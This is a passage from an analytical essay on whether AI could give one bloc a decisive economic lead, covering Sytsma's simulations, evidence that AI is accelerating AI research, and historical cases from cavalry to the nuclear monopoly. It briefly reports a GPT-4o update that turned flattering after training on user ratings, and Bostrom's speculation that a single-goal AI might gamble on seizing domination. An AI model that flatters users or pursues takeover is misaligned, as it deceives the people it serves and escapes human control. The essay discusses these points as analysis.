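Copying alone would halve the technology gap in under five years with Sytsma's values, and in about nine years at the slower rate. The tipping point is a halving time of about seven years, so in this example slower spread turns a shrinking lead into a growing one, contrary to the multipolar argument. But the lead would take 52 years to grow from twofold to fourfold, which would leave governments plenty of time to respond.

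If every rate in the example halved, including the leader's learning and reinvestment, both sides of the inequality would fall to a quarter. The gap would still close, but in 63 years instead of 32. Slowing everything equally therefore gives the follower more time without improving its position. A slowdown favours the follower only if it slows the leader's feedback more than it slows copying.

The hardware shortage greatly protects the follower here. The "stable gap" also has ρ = 0.4 and λz = −0.15, so with plentiful hardware the comparison would be 0.08 against 0.0225, and the gap would double in about five years. With these numbers, though, the leader's deployment would soon outgrow its hardware, and the shortage would return.

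### Four thousand simulated races

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from their ranges, with every value equally likely, and simulated 20 years of competition. The 4,000 runs covered head starts of four lengths, with investment adjusting either quickly or slowly. The first figure in each cell of the table is for investment that adjusts quickly, and the second is for investment that adjusts slowly.

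| Length of head start | Gap closes | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

A leader that starts level with a follower has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to become 100 times as rich per person in 20 years. If their populations are equal and the leader then puts a tenth of its income into hardware, it would spend as much in one year as the follower produces in ten.

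The results vary widely between runs. In those where the gap grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was only about 30 per cent richer on average after 20 years. A longer head start makes a 100-fold gap more likely but hardly changes how often the gap closes, because the starting size of a lead doesn't affect the tipping point.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx, meaning that the technology gap was self-reinforcing. Reinvestment in hardware was the main cause in another 80 runs, and learning from deployment alone in two. A shorter essay by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took three years.

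These percentages are easy to mistake for probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of the runs had self-reinforcing AI progress by assumption. Separating the runs by the sign of λx gives a much clearer result:

| | Number of runs | Gap closes | Reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx positive | About 2,500 | None | 78% |
| λx negative | About 1,500 | 56% | 5% |

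A reader who puts the chance of self-reinforcing progress at one in five would get a 100-fold gap in about 20 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent in Sytsma's runs. That result still depends on all the other ranges, which are unchanged. The simulations are better evidence about which assumptions matter than about what will happen.

The top of the λx range also comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma starts with AI software that doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma then supposes that automated research makes progress four times as fast for the leader alone, which adds 4.2 a year to the leader's growth rate. Assuming that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the advantage remains after rivals copy the leader, Sytsma gets about 0.5.

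But this number measures how much the gap widens each year, so it seems to belong with the constant term φ. Used as λx, it multiplies the gap, so the gap grows faster as it widens. With λx at 0.5, a 10 per cent technology lead would grow in 20 years to a ratio more than 900 digits long, even without the other feedbacks. As a constant, 0.5 a year would still produce a 100-fold technology lead in about nine years, but only if the follower didn't automate its own research in that time.

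### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still prevent a 100-fold gap if it waited to act until the leader was five times as rich. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure. In the model, it weakens β and μ, tightens the hardware bottleneck and makes the technology and hardware gaps close faster. Ecosystem containment tries to keep other countries from using the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. It weakens β and ρ and makes the deployment gap close faster.

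The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each response prevented within the 20 years.

| Response | Strength | With self-reinforcing AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The tipping-point condition explains most of this. In the worked example with slow diffusion, medium denial changes the comparison from 0.010 against 0.0075 to 0.0064 against 0.0150, so the gap halves in about 16 years instead of doubling in 52. Medium containment changes it only to 0.0090 against 0.0075, so the gap keeps growing. Containment mostly acts on ρ and λz, which don't appear in the condition when hardware is scarce.

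Denial mostly fails against self-reinforcing AI because Sytsma gave it such a small effect. Even the strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, in a range that runs up to 0.50. A policy that did more to spread the leader's technology could work better, but Sytsma didn't test one. The results without self-reinforcing AI come from only about 80 runs.

Sytsma concludes that an early, weak response works better than a late, strong one, and that a policy that can stop a twofold gap may fail against a fivefold or tenfold one. The evidence is clearest when AI progress is self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial prevented about a quarter of 100-fold gaps if the follower acted early, and far fewer if it waited. Without self-reinforcing AI, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

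In the simulation, the follower can impose these restrictions whenever it likes without losing anything. A real follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person would need to control something the leader couldn't replace. China's control of critical minerals might be an example, but the leader would have had years to find other suppliers.

### Fixed rates and missing countries

Most of the extreme results depend on the parameters staying fixed during a run. Copying may instead get easier as the gap grows, as in Nelson and Phelps's second model, where the ratio of leader to follower settles at a fixed level. Sytsma accepts that with a similar change here, many of the gaps that now grow forever would become very large but finite.

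They need not be very large. In the example with slow diffusion, the gap doubles in 52 years. But if copying speeds up as the leader pulls ahead, so that λx goes from −0.075 when the blocs are level to −0.10 when the leader's technology is three times as good, the technology lead stops growing at threefold. The income gap then settles at about fivefold, which is still a big advantage but much smaller than 100-fold.

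Catch-up could also weaken once a follower fell too far behind, as Bostrom thought it might. The "stable gap" could then have a point of no return, closing while the follower was near enough to copy quickly and growing once the follower fell too far back. That would make the size of the initial lead matter a great deal, unlike in Sytsma's version.

The model has only two blocs, with no allies and no third countries that could sell to both sides. Sytsma also compares income per person, which would mislead if allies were added. Ten allied countries, each with the leader's population and a fifth of its income per person, would count as trailing the leader fivefold, even though together they would produce twice as much. For a rival as populous as China, a gap in income per person overstates the gap in resources.

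Trade between the blocs is missing too. If the leader sells AI services to the follower, the follower's economy grows, but the leader gets the revenue and perhaps the data. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important unknown is whether λx is positive, so evidence that AI is speeding up its own development matters a lot. The best available evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

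The estimate is quite uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes visible when the internal models are included. METR found nothing that would obviously stop it within the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version.

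If this doubling is real, AI must be multiplying the work researchers get done by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so researchers have to do four to nine times as much. Cotra puts the current figure at about ten because ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

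Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, which is surprisingly close. But Cotra's calculation starts from the doubling, so it can't confirm that the doubling happened. Other estimates of how much AI helps are lower:

- Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, provided a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.
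- In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. The median for speed was 3. METR gives reasons to doubt answers of this size.
- Randomised trials no longer give a reliable figure. AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down, while newer ones speed them up, as METR's progress report for February 2026 describes. METR (2026) thinks its follow-up trial understated the gain, because more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

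These figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A programmer can finish code three times as fast and still wait just as long for an experiment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at AI research, while their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

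Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress is seeing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

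#### From faster research to a growing gap

Doubling the pace of AI progress is not enough to make λx positive. Progress would have to keep accelerating as AI improved, and the leader would have to gain more from this than its rivals did.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson discusses the first requirement by breaking the loop into three steps. Better AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings made him think the first step was much stronger than he had believed. He raised his estimate of the second step less. Progress has doubled without a matching acceleration in computing power, which counts against the view that compute is already a tight limit, but compute could become one later. The third step looked only a little stronger. He concluded that a self-sustaining acceleration "still could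 go either way", though he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even without one.

METR's assessment contains little about the second requirement, because it compares Anthropic with its own past. The figure is lower when other companies' models are included, which could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals, but the range is too wide to be sure. Rivals can also do research with capable models, including open-weight ones.

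Suppose the leader and a follower six months behind both double their pace. If the leader's capability was doubling every six months, its advantage grows from twofold to fourfold, then stays there unless the pace rises again or the follower's delay changes. In Sytsma's terms, the gap has widened once but does not feed itself. λx is positive only if the leader's AI is so much better at research that the follower cannot make up the difference with its own AI and everything it copies. There is no sign of that so far in the measured lag between American and Chinese models, which has stayed at roughly four to nine months without a clear trend, though counting unreleased models could change that conclusion.

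### Does deployment improve models?

There is some evidence of learning from deployment, β, in narrow products. In September 2025 the coding company Cursor reported that it was continually training its autocomplete model on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Autocomplete is close to an ideal case for this kind of learning because users show immediately whether they want a suggestion.

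Feedback from users is less reliable for general models, because people's approval of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct, especially when they didn't know the answer themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI trained an update to its GPT-4o model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

A large user base has not been essential either. DeepSeek came close to the American frontier in January 2025 with far fewer users than ChatGPT had. China's 1.1 billion internet users are a large potential source of data, but CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* suggests that the large share of online text in English reduces this advantage.

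It also matters who learns from a deployment. When a hospital in Brazil uses an American model over the internet, Brazil gets the service and the supplier may learn from how it is used. When the hospital runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, the developer normally can't see how it is used. Wide deployment of open models could therefore raise incomes in many countries without doing much to improve the next model. Sytsma's model doesn't capture this, because each of its two blocs learns only from its own deployment.

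### Does AI income buy a hardware lead?

The loop from income to hardware, in which companies can spend their revenue on more compute, is easier to observe. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it grew at a rate equivalent to eightfold a year, though that pace may not have lasted.

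American companies are also far ahead in investment. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. On average, each of the four American companies planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim expected Chinese models to catch up on benchmarks while the United States kept a large advantage in total computing power. In the model's terms, the technology gap can be small even when the hardware gap is wide, and the hardware gap determines how many people and businesses a country can serve with AI.

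The four companies can pay for data centres out of advertising, retail and cloud computing, which were profitable before generative AI, so much of this investment is not yet the feedback that Sytsma describes. The investment gives the United States a head start in hardware, but that lead will feed on itself only if AI brings in enough money to pay for the next round.

The $650 billion total is also a smaller share of GDP than in Sytsma's example. It is about 2 per cent of America's GDP, whereas a μ of 0.05 corresponds roughly to a country putting 5 per cent of its GDP into AI infrastructure. With μ at 0.02 and the other values unchanged, the gap in the slow-diffusion example closes instead of growing. The lead would then feed on itself only if copying took more than 22 years to halve the technology gap.

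## What the slow spread of cavalry and gunpowder did to power

Sytsma's model starts and ends with two blocs, so it can't show rivals disappearing. In the past, rivals often did disappear, sometimes because a new weapon had spread to everyone. Small states could often get the weapon, but they could not always pay for an army large enough to survive among neighbours who also had it.

### Cavalry and the size of states

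Around 1000 BCE, herders on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas learned to fight as organised cavalry, with saddles and powerful bows. They could raid a farming state and leave before its army arrived. Mounted warfare then took well over a thousand years to spread across the farming regions of Asia, Europe and North Africa.

A state facing cavalry could buy horses, raise more infantry, build walls or pay the raiders to stay away. All of this cost money, and a large state had more taxpayers to share the cost. Suppose a region can support 100,000 soldiers. If a state needs 5,000 soldiers to survive, the region has room for twenty independent states. If cavalry raises the minimum to 25,000, it has room for only four, even if all four have equally good weapons. A small state can ignore cavalry while only a distant tribe has it, so the danger to small states grows as cavalry spreads.

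Peter Turchin, who studies history mathematically, has tested this idea with several teams. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide, 2,647 of which had farming. For every century from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE, they mapped all states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of South Korea. They calculated how often each square belonged to such a state in each millennium.

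They compared this map with a simulation in which every farming square starts as an independent state. Squares beside the steppe start with advanced military technology, which gradually spreads outwards. States attack their neighbours, and a state's strength depends on its size and on institutions that help large numbers of strangers cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy or a shared religion. These institutions are a burden on the people who maintain them, so a square loses them more easily than it gains them. War helps them spread, because a conquered square may adopt the winner's institutions, and is more likely to do so where military technology is more advanced.

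The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in where and when large states existed, but only 16 per cent without the spread of military technology. In a separate statistical analysis, distance from the steppe was the best predictor of large states, ahead of how long a place had been farmed and its elevation. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe predict the evolution* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) again found that distance from the steppe and length of farming mattered.

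#### How much the fit proves

Nothing in the simulation is specific to horses. Thomas (2013), in *Did chariots & cavalry drive social complexity for 3,000 yrs.?*, objected that its "military technology" could stand for anything that gives a region influence. He wanted the simulation to start in Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and northern China, which already had complex societies in 1500 BCE, and he suspected that the results would be the same. In reply to a related complaint, Turchin said that the institutions in the model are not just any source of power, because they benefit a whole society while burdening its parts. His reply does not address where the technology starts.

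A more serious problem comes from an earlier model by James Bennett of the University of Washington, in which no technology spreads from the steppe and every farming state becomes twice as efficient at war in 700 BCE. It still accounted for 60 per cent of the variation, so a good overall fit can't show that the spread of cavalry was the cause. But Bennett's earlier model failed to produce the largest empires, such as Persia and Rome. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett 2022) reports that the simulation by Turchin and colleagues also missed the sharp rise in the size of states after 600 BCE, and that it generated thousands of tiny states that historians have no record of.

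Bennett's newer model adds an arms race between farming states and steppe cavalry, and it does reproduce this rise. It also explains more clearly why military efficiency affects the size of states. Soldiers far from their base need people to supply them, who need supplies too. As a rough illustration, suppose one supply officer can support one fighting man over 100 kilometres. Half of the army can then fight at 100 kilometres, a quarter at 200 and only about 3 per cent at 500. If each officer can support two fighting men, about 13 per cent can fight at 500 kilometres, about four times as many. Bennett estimates that efficiency roughly doubled after 600 BCE, which would have let states hold much more distant provinces.

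Thomas also suggested that large states may have spread the technology instead of resulting from it, since rulers in the Near East first wanted chariots for prestige. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, provide some evidence against this. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each of 373 societies had, and found that larger or more sophisticated states did not have better weapons a century later. World population, closeness to trade routes, and the arrival of iron and cavalry were much better predictors.

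They also found that regions that adopted military technology late tended to speed up and catch up with the leaders, until many had similar sets of weapons. This is a difficulty for the multipolar view, because weapons became more equal over the same millennia that the largest states grew much larger.

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), by Turchin and a larger team, compared 17 possible causes of complex societies. The best explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. But iron and cavalry spread to similar places at similar times, so their effects are hard to separate. These studies are also less independent than they look. A review of the field, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found that six of eight quantitative studies of social complexity used Seshat, the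 historical database that Turchin helped to create.

In *The Pivot of History*, Turchin writes that unprecedentedly large empires appeared 300 to 400 years after cavalry reached a region. China and Rome struggled to get enough horses, and he thinks they made up for it with huge numbers of infantry. The Inca had a large empire without horses, and Big Think lists them among the cases Turchin's statistical model fails to explain. Cavalry was therefore not necessary for a large empire, though it may have made one more likely.

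China is also an imperfect example. The number of states had already fallen from well over a hundred to seven main ones before the kingdom of Zhao adopted mounted archers in 307 BCE. Mass armies of conscripted infantry probably did more than cavalry to eliminate the states that had disappeared. Qin, one of the seven, had conquered the other six by 221 BCE. This history weakens the case that cavalry in particular reduced the number of states, but it supports the broader idea that more expensive warfare leaves fewer of them.

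The result was sometimes several powers rather than a single dominant one. In Bennett's model, large farming states and large nomad confederations grow in response to each other, as the Han dynasty and the Xiongnu did on either side of China's northern frontier. Large states also break up. Once a state can no longer expand, its warriors keep multiplying and compete for a fixed amount of farm produce, until a civil war splits the state in two.

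Countries might also need a minimum size to compete in AI. If remaining a serious power meant matching the $650 billion a year that the four big American companies spend, a country that could afford to spend 5 per cent of its GDP on AI would need a GDP of $13 trillion. Only the United States, China and, if it acts as one, the European Union have economies that large. The minimum is probably lower, since Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the American companies while spending much less. But if the minimum rises as AI improves, the number of powers could fall even while good models become available to everyone.

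### Why gunpowder improved fastest in Europe

China was experimenting with gunpowder weapons by the tenth century and Europe adopted them only in the 1300s, according to Reed College. Yet Europeans used them to conquer much of the world. According to Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), Europeans had brought 35 per cent of the world's land outside Antarctica under their control by 1800 and 84 per cent by 1914, though Europe itself makes up only 8 per cent.

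Both figures include former colonies such as the United States, and the earlier one is quite uncertain. Philip Hoffman, an economic historian at the California Institute of Technology, repeated the calculation for 1800 and got between 36 and 51 per cent, depending on how much of the land Europeans claimed in the Americas and Siberia he counted as under their control, but he kept the lower published figure.

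Hoffman doesn't think competition alone can explain Europe's lead. Eighteenth-century India also had constant wars, and its armies were quick to adopt new weapons, but most of the innovations came from the West. He therefore models war as a tournament, in which contestants may make enormous efforts to win a prize. Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, which might be territory, trade or glory. A ruler who decides to fight pays a fixed cost b to set up an army and a tax system. He then raises resources z, and each unit costs him c in political trouble, such as tax revolts or angry nobles. His chance of winning equals his share of the resources that the two rulers raise, so ruler 1 expects to gain

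P·z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

If each ruler chooses the amount that is best for him, given what the other does, they raise P/(c₁ + c₂) between them. Both are willing to fight only if

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

where c₂ is the higher of the two political costs. The table shows what happens when the fixed cost is 1 and the prize is worth 20.

| Political costs of the two rulers | Smallest prize worth fighting over | Resources spent on war |
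|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 16 | 5 |
| 1 and 4 | 25 | None, because one ruler won't fight |

Western Europe resembled the top row, with well-matched rulers who could raise taxes fairly easily. India was closer to the second row, where rulers fight but can't raise much money. China often resembled the bottom row, because it was so much larger than its neighbours that few would challenge it.

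Hoffman then links military spending to technology, because before 1800 armies improved their weapons mainly by using them and seeing what worked. He compares this to drawing straws, where each unit of spending allows one more draw and the longest straw is the best innovation. Both rulers can copy that innovation afterwards, so each also learns from his enemy's spending. The bayonet, for example, let one soldier do the jobs of both the musketeer and the pikeman who had protected him from cavalry.

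European governments paid for many draws by spending heavily on war. In the 1780s France spent over 7 per cent of its GDP on war, including the debts from earlier wars, and Britain spent 12 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the United States at the end of the Cold War. Relative to wages, military spending per person was at least 2.4 times as high in France as in China, and at least 3.2 times as high in Britain as in China.

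China also had to divide its spending between two kinds of warfare. Until at least the seventeenth century, guns were of little use against nomads, who had no cities to bombard and could easily ride away from infantry. The best defence was mounted archers, a technology more than two thousand years old that had little room left for improvement. China learned nothing about guns from the money it spent on archers.

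Copying was much easier within Europe than between Europe and Asia. European rulers were close together, spied on each other, and hired the same gunsmiths, military architects and mercenaries. An Asian ruler could hire European experts too, but this was expensive, and his country might lack craftsmen with the other skills those experts needed. In the model, such barriers are enough to create a lasting lead. They also explain how rivals within Europe could stay evenly matched while Europe as a whole moved ahead.

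#### China's long peace

The historian Tonio Andrade thinks China stayed militarily competitive for longer than many historians assume. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), he says a "Great Military Divergence" between China and the West ran from the mid-eighteenth century into the nineteenth. Chinese infantry may have been firing in alternating rows, to keep up continuous fire with slow-loading guns, as early as the late fourteenth century, some two hundred years before Europeans. Drawing on Andrade's work, Hoffman concludes that by 1700 European warships were probably better than Chinese ones, but European infantry drill was not. In 1662 the Chinese commander Koxinga captured the main Dutch fort on Taiwan after a nine-month siege.

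Andrade attributes China's later decline to a lack of practice. In the 1750s the Qing dynasty destroyed the Zunghars, its last powerful enemy on the steppe, and it then fought few major wars until Britain attacked in 1839. By then Chinese forces were hopelessly outgunned. Like Hoffman, Andrade thinks armies improve when serious enemies force them to.

European warfare doesn't match this account perfectly. By Hoffman's figures, the main European powers were at war 71 per cent of the time between 1550 and 1600, but only 29 per cent between 1750 and 1800, just when Andrade thinks Europe was pulling ahead. Hoffman argues that spending remained high and deliberate research gradually replaced learning on the battlefield. That is plausible, but it means the later and larger part of Europe's lead needs a somewhat different explanation from the earlier part.

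Hoffman and Andrade also reverse the usual argument about how technology affects multipolarity. In their accounts, Europe's division among several powers made military technology improve quickly, while China's dominance in East Asia let its weapons fall behind. If rivals today compete closely while technology advances, their rivalry may be driving the progress, and the pace of progress may not be what keeps them close.

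### Disease, local allies and money

Some historians think weapons had much less to do with European expansion. In the Americas, smallpox and other diseases killed huge numbers of people who had no immunity. Hoffman replies that Chinese, Ottoman or Indian invaders would have had the same advantage, so disease can't explain why the invaders were European. But disease could still be why the invasion succeeded, and much of the land that Europeans held in 1800 was in the Americas.

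Local allies were just as important. When Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521, he had 904 Europeans and about 75,000 Native American allies. Hoffman argues that the allies joined him because his weapons made victory possible. For instance, his thirteen small warships could defeat the Aztecs' canoes on the lake around the city. Both explanations can be right, since neither Cortés nor his allies could have taken the city alone.

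Hoffman defines gunpowder technology so broadly that it could explain almost any victory, which makes the question harder to settle. His definition covers swords, lances, armour, training and administration as well as guns, because he wants to include everything that made victory more likely. Hoffman himself says that Francisco Pizarro's greatest advantages over the Inca were horsemen with swords and lances, and the discipline of his men.

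The political scientist J. C. Sharman goes further in *Myths of military revolution*, pointing out that the features historians associate with Europe's new way of war, such as large, drilled armies, were absent from its expeditions overseas. He thinks Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by winning local support and especially by deferring to powerful Asian and African rulers. In *Empires of the Weak*, he adds that Europeans came to dominate the seas largely by default, because many of those rulers cared little about war and trade at sea.

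Sharman's objection is strongest for Asia before about 1750. Hoffman's 35 per cent is a share of land, much of it thinly populated. In 1800 Qing China had about a third of the world's people and was fully independent. Europeans took most of their Asian and African territory later, often with industrial weapons and steamships. Nearly two-thirds of the land they gained outside Europe by 1914 came after 1800.

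In India, money may have mattered more than better guns. From 1765 the British East India Company collected the taxes of Bengal, one of the richest parts of India, and used them to pay an army made up mostly of Indians. Its Maratha opponents had good artillery and infantry with European-style training. The historian Randolf Cooper argues that the Company beat them in 1803 largely because it had better credit and could hire away their soldiers and officers. His account is a bigger problem for a theory based on guns than for Hoffman's model, in which the ruler who can raise resources more easily tends to win.

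### Did cannon defeat the nobles?

Cannon may have changed the distribution of power within states too. A medieval noble with a strong castle could defy his king for months. Guns that could break down walls were expensive, so kings could afford more of them than nobles could, and many historians have argued that this let kings subdue the nobility. Kinkel (2019), in a review of *Empires of the Weak*, summarises a related argument that guns and new kinds of fortress forced rulers to keep larger armies, which required larger bureaucracies.

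France is the best example. Hoffman describes how Charles VII's artillery helped drive the English out of their French strongholds at the end of the Hundred Years War. But by the 1440s Charles had also gained a regular tax and a standing army, which gave him power over the nobles independently of the artillery. The tax also paid for the guns.

The attacker's advantage didn't last either. After France invaded Italy in 1494 with powerful artillery, Italian architects designed fortresses that could withstand cannon and fire back effectively. Later in the sixteenth century, Dutch towns with such defences held out against Spain, then the strongest power in Europe. A new fortress cost far more than most nobles could pay, but a rich town could afford one, so artillery weakened castle owners without always strengthening kings.

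In Germany, regional princes often gained the most from gunpowder. In 1523 three of them bombarded the castle of Franz von Sickingen, a knight who had gone to war against one of them, and he died of his wounds soon after it fell. Artillery concentrated power within the princes' territories but did not strengthen the emperor above them. Poland's kings also had artillery, yet the country's nobles became more powerful.

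The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. The timing of this decline doesn't fit cannon as the cause, although the decline resembles the effect of cavalry on the size of states. Germany still had around 300 small territories in 1789, after more than four centuries of gunpowder. Napoleon's wars and the settlements that followed reduced them to 39 by 1815.

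Cannon probably helped central rulers, but regular taxes and permanent armies seem to have mattered more. Power moved from local lords to the central government, but a stronger state didn't always mean a stronger king. In Britain and the Netherlands, the ruler had to share power with representative assemblies, and Hoffman notes that both countries raised high taxes per person because those assemblies were powerful.

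### Several powers in Europe, few outside it

Gunpowder didn't give one state control of Europe. An H-France review of Hoffman's book describes the tournament as a system that improved weapons while keeping any single power from dominating the continent. The strongest states could also survive losing a war. In seven major powers, no ruler lost the throne after defeat by a foreign enemy between 1498 and 1789.

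Scholars disagree about why Europe stayed divided. *Spread of the cycles* points to geography, since mountains and other barriers separate Europe's best farmland, while northern China has one large fertile core. Hoffman prefers political history, such as the lack of strong states after the fall of Rome. Gunpowder plays little part in either explanation. It reached a continent that was already divided and helped its larger states compete.

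The same competition was disastrous for many people elsewhere, because private adventurers and trading companies could take weapons and methods developed for European wars and use them overseas. By 1914 Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's land and Russia about a sixth, with France, Germany and others some way behind. The world was multipolar by a count of great powers, but it made little difference to most Africans and Indians that their rulers came from several European countries instead of one.

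Africa shows that the two can go together. In 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. Europeans controlled roughly a tenth of Africa in 1870 and nine-tenths by 1914. In a blog post about Hoffman's book, Turchin points out that even formally independent countries in the remaining 16 per cent of the world, such as China and the Ottoman Empire, were not truly independent.

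Rivalry among the leading powers sometimes helped a weaker country. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought or received rifles from France, Russia and even Italy, and used them to defeat an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Japan went further by copying European industry and military organisation as well as weapons, and became a great power. Most other countries could buy guns too, but guns were seldom enough without tax revenue, factories and trained officers.

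## When a large lead does not become domination

Ethiopia kept its independence in 1896 because conquering it would have required more than the Italian government was willing to commit. A leading power can face the same problem even with a weapon that nobody else has. As Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. It didn't use them to take over the world, or even to push Soviet troops out of eastern Europe.

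### Four years with the only bomb

The American nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of the political scientist Paul Avey's book *Tempting Fate*, the United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, 13 in 1947 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 of its bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack. About half of the 303 practice runs missed by more than three kilometres, too far for a bomb as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima to destroy its target.

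The Soviet Union also had 175 army divisions, while the Western allies could field about ten against an attack in Europe. American planners thought the Red Army could overrun continental Europe in about six months. They planned to retreat to Britain and Egypt, bomb Soviet industry, and then raise an army to retake Europe, much as in the Second World War but with atomic bombs. Although only the United States had these bombs, the Soviet Union could hold western Europe hostage with its tanks.

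Politics held the Americans back too. President Truman kept the bombs out of military custody in peacetime, and few officials knew how many there were. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. They didn't want another war or the blame for starting one.

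The shortage of bombs was partly a choice. After 1945 the United States sent most of its soldiers home, and American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) describes how the scientists who had built the bombs began returning to civilian jobs. A government seeking domination would have kept them at work. By June 1950 the country had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way flights. The United States still did not attack, so the shortage can't fully explain its restraint.

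People with a large lead may hold back from trying to dominate because they fear losing what they already have, distrust their own plans and need to persuade colleagues. Bostrom doubted that an AI system would hold back for these reasons. An AI with a single goal might take the gamble.

The American nuclear monopoly had some effect on Soviet behaviour. Soviet troops left Iran in 1946, Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, and when American and British aircraft broke the blockade of Berlin, he accepted defeat instead of escalating. Avey attributes this caution partly to the bomb, though he found little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders viewed it during the Berlin crisis. But Stalin had started the blockade during the monopoly, and he kept control of eastern Europe and continued his own bomb programme.

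#### Nine countries in eighty years

After the Soviet test, the bomb spread slowly. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks armaments, still counts only nine, with about 12,187 warheads between them. The United States and Russia own the great majority.

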